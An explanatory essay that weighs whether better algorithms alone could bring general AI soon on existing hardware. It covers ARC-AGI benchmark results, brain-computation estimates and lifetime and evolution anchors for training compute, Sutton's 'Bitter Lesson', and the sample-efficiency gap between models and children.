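# Could better algorithms bring general AI soon without more computing power?

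## What does the claim say?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical AI system that can learn and do most of the cognitive work a human can. Over the past decade, developers have pursued it largely by building bigger systems, which take more data and far more computing power to train. Some researchers think today's data centres could already support a human-like mind if someone wrote the right algorithms. In one version of this view, general AI could follow within years if researchers combined existing deep learning with a child's way of learning and a design that lets the system remember, plan and act.

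### Basic concepts

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all current AI. A deep network consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the network's parameters. The largest language models, which learn by predicting text, have hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across a huge amount of data. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed.

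A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Researchers write these totals as powers of ten, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses a hundred times as much compute as one of 10²³.

Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and training compute while keeping broadly the same method. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it was the dominant approach to general AI from 2019 to 2024 because test scores kept rising without further changes to the network's design.

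Algorithmic progress is the fall in training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains it as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training compute. The factor by which the required compute falls is the compute-equivalent gain, and multiplying it by the training compute used gives the effective compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given skill, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method is equivalent to a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one. The name "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, since the usual measurements also include gains from better data.

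Forecasters do not agree on what would count as general AI. The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI defines it in terms of economic work, and EconoTimes (2026) pointed out in a report on the company's GPT-6 Astra model that a puzzle score does not show whether a model meets that standard. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and fail the ARC Prize Foundation's. A company might train it at great expense on the tasks of one profession after another until it could do most paid work, and it might still need a thousand times more practice than a person to learn something new. A forecast date means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used.

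### ARC-AGI as a test

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then produce the exact output for a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses small turn-based games without instructions, so the solver has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the original set to measure how well a system learns, as distinct from how much it can already do. In Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) the contribution of each task to a system's intelligence is, schematically,

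skill × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (priors + experience),

where priors are the knowledge the system starts with. Unlimited practice therefore drives the score down even as skill goes up. An original ARC task supplies 3.3 worked examples on average and presupposes little beyond what Chollet took to be near-innate human knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. People take about 30 seconds over a task in the first version and about 300 seconds over one in the second.

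AI scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen quickly. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry in the foundation's annual competition scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. On ARC-AGI-3, leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that manages its context, tools and repeated attempts. With a different harness, the same model scored 99.9%.

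Scores on the third version can't be compared with scores on the earlier ones. For each level, the scorers divide the number of actions a person needs by the number the system takes, then square the result. A system that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1% for that level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

A high score on the grid puzzles may also not always reflect quick learning. The foundation found Google's Gemini 3 using ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the numbering or the name of the test. The foundation infers that ARC puzzles are well represented in the model's training, and it suspects that leading models have been trained, intentionally or not, on very large numbers of similar puzzles. Chollet's formula penalises that much practice, but the percentage score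 does not account for it.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

"Better algorithms could bring general AI soon" can mean two things. The fixed-compute claim is that developers could build general AI with training runs no larger than today's. The weaker, main-driver claim is that algorithms, more than hardware, will determine how soon general AI arrives.

The main-driver claim can be true even when the stronger fixed-compute claim is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that today's methods would need 10²⁹ FLOP to produce general AI, that the largest run so far used 10²⁶, and that no algorithm could produce it with less than 10²⁷. Over some years, researchers cut the requirement a hundredfold, to 10²⁷, and developers build data centres that can carry out a run of that size, ten times larger than before, so general AI arrives. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 100 and hardware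 a factor of 10, which makes the main-driver claim true, but the fixed-compute claim is false because 10²⁶ FLOP could never have been enough.

The opposite could also happen. An algorithm that needs only 10²⁶ FLOP might exist but stay undiscovered for fifty years, while growth in hardware lets existing methods reach general AI in fifteen. The arrival date would then depend on hardware growth, even though today's compute would have been enough with the undiscovered algorithm.

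Much of the case for early general AI supports only the weaker claim. Epoch AI, for example, notes that very fast progress in algorithms and data could let laboratories build general AI with much less compute than today's software would need, and therefore much sooner. But today's software may need far more compute than developers now have, so even a large reduction could still leave general AI needing more than they have.

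Real cases are also harder to score than the invented one. Some improvements are scale-dependent, which means their compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. If a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 in a small run and a factor of 100 in a large one, part of the saving depends on having enough compute for the large run. Dividing the credit between algorithms and hardware is then partly a matter of convention, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about which was the main driver.

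### The chain of premises

The strong version of the argument has five premises: present hardware is enough; the missing parts are few, and they are software; those parts are developmental learning and an agent architecture; researchers can find them without larger machines; and they will find them soon. The conclusion is that general AI will arrive soon, on existing machines.

The premise about hardware would be false if no system could reach human-level ability with the computation used in today's largest training runs. Nobody can yet prove that, so the argument depends on estimates of how much computation a human brain does. A high estimate weakens the premise without refuting it, since a machine might do the same work in fewer operations. A low estimate supports the premise but leaves out evolution's contribution to the design of a newborn's brain, which developers would have to supply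 some other way.

The idea that current AI is missing only a few pieces of software could be wrong in three ways. Larger versions of current models might keep improving until they amounted to general AI, without any new kinds of software. Each remaining weakness might need its own fix, so that the list of missing parts kept growing. Or current models might lack experience, such as data about the physical world, which no change of program would provide.

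Developmental learning is learning in stages from a limited stream of experience, guided by curiosity and interaction, as a child does. An agent architecture connects learned networks to memory, goals, planning and action in a continuing loop. The claim that these two are the missing parts is a guess. It would be wrong if researchers built both into a system, gave it ample compute, and found that it still learned new skills far more slowly than a person. It would also be wrong if general AI arrived without them.

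Researchers need compute to find better algorithms because they have to test their ideas. If they can't tell a good idea from a bad one without a training run larger than any so far, they will need bigger machines to find the right algorithm, even if it would run on small ones. Evidence that important improvements were undetectable at small scale would count heavily against the premise that researchers can find the algorithm with existing computing power.

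The claim that general AI will arrive "soon" can be tested only if it includes a date, and it is wrong if that date passes without general AI. Until then, the best evidence is how long earlier ideas took to go from proposal to working system.

The strong conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The main-driver claim requires much less. It could be true even if present hardware is insufficient and the decisive algorithms have nothing to do with children or agents.

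### From Turing's child machine to the present

Most of this argument is more than seventy years old. Alan Turing (1950) introduced the "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He put the brain's storage capacity between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, favoured the low end, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ to play the game well, at least against a blind opponent. He thought faster machines were probably unnecessary, because the computer parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

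The remaining task was to write the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at this rate some sixty people might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the newborn brain has so little built-in mechanism that a programmer could easily imitate it. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution does, except that the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause. Turing expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. He warned readers that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

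His confident estimate that the hardware was nearly sufficient has been wrong for every method tried since, which counts against the fixed-compute claim. Ordinary computers passed 10⁹ binary digits of storage decades ago, and no machine of that size played the game well. The models that now hold fluent conversations have hundreds of billions of parameters, so even at one binary digit per parameter they exceed his figure more than a hundredfold. However, 10⁹ might still be enough with the right child program, which programmers may not have found yet.

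In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt took up the idea of a learning machine with the perceptron, which adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. By 1971, most of the field had turned to rules that programmers hand-wrote from human expertise. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, modern deep networks are in effect stacks of perceptrons, and their success needed both training methods and machines that Rosenblatt did not have.

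The same article, from an AI news site, describes the current dispute. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that scaling language models alone will lead to human-level AI. He is betting on systems that learn by observation how the world works and use that knowledge to choose actions, which is close to the combination of developmental learning and agent architecture described above. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects a return to an age of research, "just with big computers". He is saying that a shortage of new ideas now limits progress, which is close to the main-driver claim, but he assumes that researchers will have very large computers.

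### The rival view: "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) drew the opposite conclusion from seventy years of AI research. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their computation were fixed, because it nearly is over a single project. The obvious way to improve a program is then to build in human knowledge of the subject. This helps at first and then stops helping, and meanwhile computation becomes so much cheaper that a simpler method overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Sutton's examples are the massive search that beat the world chess champion in 1997, search and self-play in Go some twenty years later, statistical methods in speech recognition, and deep networks in computer vision.

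The essay's criticism applies most strongly to agent architectures. Sutton complains of researchers who built systems to work the way they thought their own minds worked, and a hand-drawn arrangement of memory, goals and planning can easily be an example of that. Turing's child machine is less open to this criticism, since it has little built in and learns the rest. Chollet, by contrast, recommends that anyone aiming at human-like general intelligence start from built-in knowledge of the kind infants seem to have, including knowledge of objects. Sutton lists objects and space among the things designers should leave for the machine to discover.

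Defenders of new algorithms can fairly reply that Sutton's lesson is about which methods scale, and leaves open whether researchers need new ones. Every victory he describes involved a change of method as well as more computation. He ends by calling for "meta-methods" that can find structure in the world for themselves, which suggests that researchers don't yet have all the methods they need. ARC-AGI-1 is a later example. Language models that answered directly kept doing poorly on it however large they became, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, and the breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which spent extra computation reasoning through each problem before answering. This method was new, and it also improves with more computation.

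The reply helps the main-driver claim more than the fixed-compute claim. Sutton selects famous cases and doesn't measure how much of each success came from the method and how much from the hardware, so his history cannot show that hardware contributed most. But the methods he praises succeeded because they improved as computation grew. Someone who accepts his history and still expects general AI from training runs of today's size has to explain why the next such method wouldn't need more computation.

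## Is today's hardware already enough for human-level intelligence?

Turing could do little more than guess at the brain's capacity. Researchers now calculate it from counts of brain cells and estimates of how often they fire, and express it as a speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). That speed indicates what kind of computer could run a human-level mind once someone had built one. The fixed-compute claim is about training such a mind, so its defenders have to estimate the size of a training run from the brain's speed, and most of the disagreement is about how to do that.

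### How much computation does a brain do?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, asked what speed would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warned that his numbers were back-of-the-envelope calculations and that neuroscientists had reached no consensus.

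The estimate Carlsmith trusts most comes from counting signals between neurons. Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the work, he says a brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes crossing synapses each second. A simple model uses about 1 FLOP to calculate a spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

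That budget also includes between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The upper end is enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the neuron's voltage. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this model more detailed than necessary.

The count could still be too low. It assumes that the same total covers the changes by which a brain learns, and that other signalling in the brain, such as slower chemical signals, adds little. Some researchers have also trained a deep network to reproduce a single neuron's behaviour in fine detail, and if every neuron needed a model like that, the whole brain could require about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so modelling each one may be wasteful. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

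As a check, Carlsmith scales up from a task that both brains and machines can do. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise around ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much compute, or 10¹² FLOP/s. He also supposes that 1% of the visual cortex's capacity is used for this kind of sorting. The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, has perhaps 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so the sorting would use 0.01–0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. More extreme assumptions give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

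This agrees well with the synapse count, but the agreement is weak support because Carlsmith calls two of the inputs "very made-up". A similar estimate based on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, fits less well. Deep networks that predict the firing of retinal cells seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

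Physics sets a rough limit on how much computing a brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with that much power, erasing bits as ordinary chips do, could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit isn't strict, because a brain's operations need not resemble FLOP and a computation can in theory erase very few bits. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and brain hardware, argues for a tighter limit in *Brain Efficiency*. He adds up the minimum energy that the brain's wiring and synapses would need, and concludes that the brain works within about a factor of ten of what physics allows. If he is right, a brain cannot be doing vastly more computation than estimates based on its synapse count. A single modern graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, would then have roughly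 a brain's computing speed.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for human-level intelligence, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 10²¹. A GPU that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them could reach 10¹⁵. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷.

### A human lifetime as a training run

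Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, used his work in a 2020 draft report on when developers might be able to afford "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. One of her estimates, the lifetime anchor, bases the computation needed for training on what a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

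Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The table compares both figures with the computation in a human lifetime.

| Speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | GPT-4's training compute, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training compute, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
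| 10¹⁵ (central figure) | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ (under 10% chance that more is needed) | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Grok 4's training used more compute than a human brain does in a lifetime, for every estimate in Carlsmith's main range. It would have used less only if matching a brain took more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This is the best numerical argument for the fixed-compute claim, but it also raises a problem for it. On the central estimate, GPT-4 was trained with twenty times the computation of a human lifetime, yet it still could not do much of the cognitive work that an adult does. Two explanations fit the arithmetic equally well. The algorithms may be at fault, in which case a better one would have produced a human-level mind from a twentieth of the compute. Or a human lifetime may be the wrong anchor, because its FLOP count leaves out something that a machine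 would have to spend compute on.

Cotra leaned heavily towards the second. She assumed that human engineers would need about 1,000 times as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime, which raises the estimate from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. After she also ruled out very low values, her median was about 10²⁸. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report, she gave this lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight. She gave 65% to estimates based on a system as fast as a brain but with the training needs of a neural network. These were between 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

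Whether present training runs have passed the lifetime anchor depends largely on the factor of 1,000. Grok 4's run was 500 times larger than necessary without that factor, but twenty times too small with Cotra's adjustments. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that real training compute grows 3.6 times a year, and at that rate a twentyfold increase takes two to three years. If Cotra's adjustments are right, the fixed-compute claim would be false, but the extra hardware needed for general AI would be modest by the industry's standards.

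### Should machines pay a penalty?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues against the penalty in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a particular learning algorithm, that this algorithm differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, that people could understand it, though nobody does yet, and that researchers will eventually work it out. Under those assumptions, he thinks there is a more than one-in-four chance that training a system all the way to transformative AI would cost less than $10 million.

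One of Cotra's two main reasons for doubting such a low estimate was that many companies could already have afforded a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have cost about $10 million in 2019, when DeepMind had already used 10²³ FLOP on AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough for transformative AI, one of these companies would probably have built it. Byrnes replies that no company can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. His reply is sound, but if the failure of ordinary deep learning at 10²⁴ FLOP isn't evidence against the anchor, then the successes of ordinary deep learning aren't evidence for it either, and the anchor can't be tested directly until someone finds the missing algorithm.

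Cotra's other reason was that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, typically taking 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Byrnes objects that Carlsmith had already translated neurons into computer operations, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422* (2026), objects that most of Cotra's comparisons, which included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same penalty twenty years earlier or later.

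Byrnes goes further and expects the factor to fall well below 1 once engineers have spent a few years refining the algorithm. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Carlsmith's figure resembles the computing power needed to simulate the calculator. Simulating a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a regular rhythm might require modeling all 30 cells and their connections, while a programmer could produce the rhythm with one line of code containing a sine function.

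These replies answer the comparisons with kidneys and leaves, but not another of Cotra's reasons. Many models already needed far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and this inefficiency lies in the learning algorithm, which Carlsmith's figure doesn't cover. Byrnes deals with it by assuming a brain-like algorithm that learns from as little data as a brain does. Someone who expects general AI from deep learning combined with child-like learning and an agent architecture can't rely on that assumption, because Byrnes's argument supposes that the algorithm is something other than deep learning. They would need separate evidence that the added parts remove most of the inefficiency.

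### What evolution contributed

A newborn's brain is the product of a long search by evolution. If that search counts as training, a lifetime of learning is only the last and smallest part of the computation. Cotra's evolution anchor estimates the rest. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm. According to Epoch AI, the total since the first neurons comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, some 200 trillion times Grok 4's training run. If general AI needed anything like that much, today's hardware would be far from enough.

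Cotra gave this anchor 10% of her weight, and there are good reasons to think its estimate is too high for an engineering project. Evolution makes random changes and gets its only feedback from which animals survive and reproduce. Training a deep network is far more directed, because the computer calculates which way to adjust each parameter. Engineers can also study brains and copy what they find. Still, the estimate is not a safe upper bound, because it counts the computation inside the animals but not the computation needed to simulate their world.

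Defenders of the lifetime anchor often reply that the genome is too small to carry much of what evolution "learned". The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, recording all their strengths would take more than ten thousand times as many bits as the genome holds. An adult's knowledge of French or plumbing therefore has to come from experience, and the genome can supply only general rules for growing a brain, some instincts, and a way of learning.

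Byrnes takes a similar view in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He accepts that human intelligence depends on some finely tuned design, such as the layout of the brain's networks and the settings of its learning rules, but he thinks a small team of programmers could get these right with some trial and error. Cannell adds that the main parts of the human brain also occur in other mammals, and human ancestors had too little time after diverging from other apes to evolve a fundamentally new architecture.

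The genome's small size shows that we don't inherit a trained mind, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard the design was to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, yet guessing it could take more than 10³⁸ attempts. Cotra's genome anchor is meant to capture the possibility that a small design is hard to find. It assumes a system that has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, but needs years of experience to reveal whether a change to those parameters helped, much as a genome is tested over a lifetime. The median estimate for training such a system was about 10³³ FLOP, two million times the compute used to train Grok 4.

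The fixed-compute claim could still be true, because it limits the size of a training run and people can also find designs by thinking. If researchers work out the right learning rules from mathematics or neuroscience, they won't have to repeat evolution's search. But they will have to repeat part of it if they can find the rules only by testing enormous numbers of candidates on computers. We can't tell from the genome's size which of these is true.

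### Memory and bandwidth

A computer with enough FLOP/s can still be inadequate if it cannot store a mind's knowledge or fetch it quickly enough. Carlsmith set these limits aside and warned that his figures alone could not show which actual machines would suffice. He mentioned a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

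Byrnes and Cannell disagree most about memory. In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed. He set a high bar for "human-level", the ability to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, but he assumed that programmers had already had several years to make the algorithm efficient. His estimate covers only running the finished system, not training it.

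To get there, he lowered Carlsmith's estimate. He preferred 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second and thought 1 FLOP was enough for each. He then cut the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 for implementing the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons, but he did not justify this step in detail. He called 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, and the card can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

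For memory, Byrnes argued that an adult stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. That is equivalent to memorising 100 bits every second for 25 years. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through all of it 100 times a second. In June 2024, Byrnes admitted that the 10-gigabyte figure looked doubtful. Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and Byrnes felt more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes. He did not change his odds, but the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system that needed 100 would not fit on it.

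Cannell estimates the memory needed by counting the brain's synapses instead of its knowledge. He agrees that one GPU is fast enough to run a brain-sized circuit, but calculates that it has less than a thousandth of the memory. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the circuit, and could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he added that the RTX 4090 reaches its advertised speed only when multiplying large, dense grids of numbers. A brain's connections are sparse, and he thought imitating them on such hardware would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁴.

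Their underlying disagreement is about compression. Byrnes thinks a machine can store an adult's knowledge compactly and ignore most of the brain's synapses. Cannell thinks efficient circuits are never compact, because compressed knowledge takes more computation each time the system uses it. Byrnes answers that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, stores language compactly and still appears to need about a tenth as much computation per "thought" as the brain's language areas. That comparison depends on equating one pass through GPT-3 with a third of a second of human thinking, which is hard to check.

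The dispute matters less for data centres than it appears to. If Cannell is right, a gaming computer is far too small, but developers already train leading models on many times more than 1,000 GPUs. His correction for sparse connections would raise the lifetime anchor to 10¹⁷ × 10⁹ = 10²⁶ FLOP, still a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

Bandwidth could be a bigger problem for training, because a child learns things in order. A card that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take about thirty years to complete a lifetime of 10²³ FLOP. A thousand cards could do it in under two weeks, but only if they could work on one mind together without spending most of their time waiting for data from each other. Running 1,000 copies at normal speed would not make any one copy learn faster. Byrnes notes that AlphaStar's training took 14 days for 10²³ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁴ might take 140 days if a brain-like algorithm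 could be split across chips equally well. He argues that it probably could, since most of the brain's connections are short and would stay within a single chip, though he says he is no expert.

### Does enough compute imply enough intelligence?

Cannell has a more general reason for believing that the hardware is nearly sufficient. He proposes that the capability of a brain or a machine is roughly proportional to its total training compute, meaning operations per step multiplied by the number of steps. He estimates that a honey bee's brain does about 10¹⁷ operations before maturity, a raven's 2 × 10²² and a human's 10²⁵, while GPT-3's training took 3 × 10²³. This ranking broadly matches common opinion about which are more intelligent. In his exchange with Byrnes, he added that it matters fairly little whether the compute goes into a larger network or more training data.

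The pattern is suggestive, but Cannell chose the 16 or so systems himself, and many of them do such different things that any ranking is subjective. For example, it is hard to say whether a program that plays Go at a professional level is more capable than a lizard. The rule also seems to overestimate some recent models. GPT-4's training used about twice the compute that Cannell attributes to a human brain, and Grok 4's about fifty times as much, so both should be at least as capable as a person. Cannell allows for this by treating compute as a limit on what a system can achieve, and he accepts that general AI may also need new algorithms. Read this way, the rule supports the premise that today's hardware is sufficient, but gives no reason to think anyone will find the algorithms to make good use of it.

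Evidence from the brain has the same weakness. The brain proves that some physical system can produce human intelligence on 20 watts, but it doesn't show how to build another. Carlsmith compares his method to planning a brick bridge by studying an old steel one. A careful engineer could work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do what the steel does, and the new bridge might need far fewer, since nobody has shown that the old design was the most efficient. But someone who didn't know how to build a bridge couldn't build one just because they had enough bricks.

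He draws the same distinction for AI. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level system, but he gives no odds that 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train one. He expects that creating the software could be extremely difficult even with a fast enough computer, and that the compute and data needed for training could remain far out of reach after the hardware to run the trained system became cheap.

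## Can a machine learn the way a child does?

A human lifetime is a good guide to the size of a training run only if a machine can learn from roughly as much experience as a person gets, which no current system does. Advocates of developmental learning blame the training method. Developers typically train a language model on an enormous collection of text in random order, then keep its parameters fixed. A child starts with simple things, pursues whatever seems interesting, handles objects, talks with people and goes on learning for decades. If those differences explain why children need so little data, copying them could greatly reduce the computing power needed for training.

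### How large is the gap?

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens processes about 100,000 times as much language as a person does while growing up. Patel puts the ratio close to a million, which would require training on 200 trillion tokens.

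Other skills show a similar gap. A person can become competitive at StarCraft II in less than a year, while DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then about 13,300 years of play against versions of itself. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel calculates that even if the teenager's first 16 years all count as preparation, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars.

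Patel thinks the gap persists after a model's basic training. To teach a model one professional skill, companies hire hundreds of experts to write worked examples and marking guides. The model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He suspects AI has improved mainly because developers supply more and better data, and he sees little clear progress in sample efficiency.

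Low sample efficiency doesn't have to stop AI from doing paid work. Patel acknowledges that a company can spread the cost of teaching a model accountancy over billions of later uses. Sample efficiency therefore matters much more under the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of general AI than under OpenAI's.

### Is the comparison fair?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, posted on the online forum LessWrong shortly before Patel's essay, argued that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenage driver already knows a great deal about roads, objects and other people, whereas a new network starts with random parameters. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game to remove clues that people normally use. For example, they disguised meaningful objects as plain blocks and hid which surfaces a player could stand on. When they masked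 the main visual clues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and explored nearly at random. Most such changes hardly affected a learning program tested on a smaller version of the game, because it had never relied on prior knowledge.

People get this knowledge from evolution, childhood, or both. Patel doubts that evolution supplied much of it directly, because the genome is small. He adds that basic training should already have made up for any head start, yet models still need enormous amounts of data for each further skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. This is a good objection to explaining everything by prior knowledge, but Patel doesn't measure how much data an extra skill requires. Companies may buy so many examples because they want expert reliability, which also takes people years to reach.

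Another reply is that children receive far more data than a word count suggests. The LessWrong writer estimates how much reaches a child's brain through the eyes. One eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying around 10 bits a second, and the second eye adds about 20% more information. That makes 1.2 × 10⁷ bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 2 × 10⁸ seconds a child spends awake by age 12. A collection of 40 trillion text tokens, at 4 bits each, has 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this estimate, the child gets about 15 times as much data as the model.

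Patel's figure for all the senses is only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Even at 16 bits per token, 200 billion tokens would be 1/750 of the estimate for vision alone. The disagreement is largely about how much of the signal is new. The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, points out that sensory input is extremely repetitive, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Gwern thinks an image amounts to a few hundred or a thousand tokens.

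The abilities of blind and deaf people are the best evidence against the sensory explanation. Byrnes, replying to the LessWrong essay, put vision at more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, though he hadn't checked the figure. Yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million words. So the volume of sensory data can't be what makes people efficient learners. Touch and movement might still matter, since blind people have both.

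Trained models can also learn quickly from their context, the material they are currently processing. A leading model will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example, without any change to its parameters. A deep network can therefore learn from very few examples once it has the right background, but acquiring that background takes a lot of data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on 100 million words did not learn reliably from examples in their context. It cites earlier research in which the necessary internal circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times as many words as Patel's adult has encountered.

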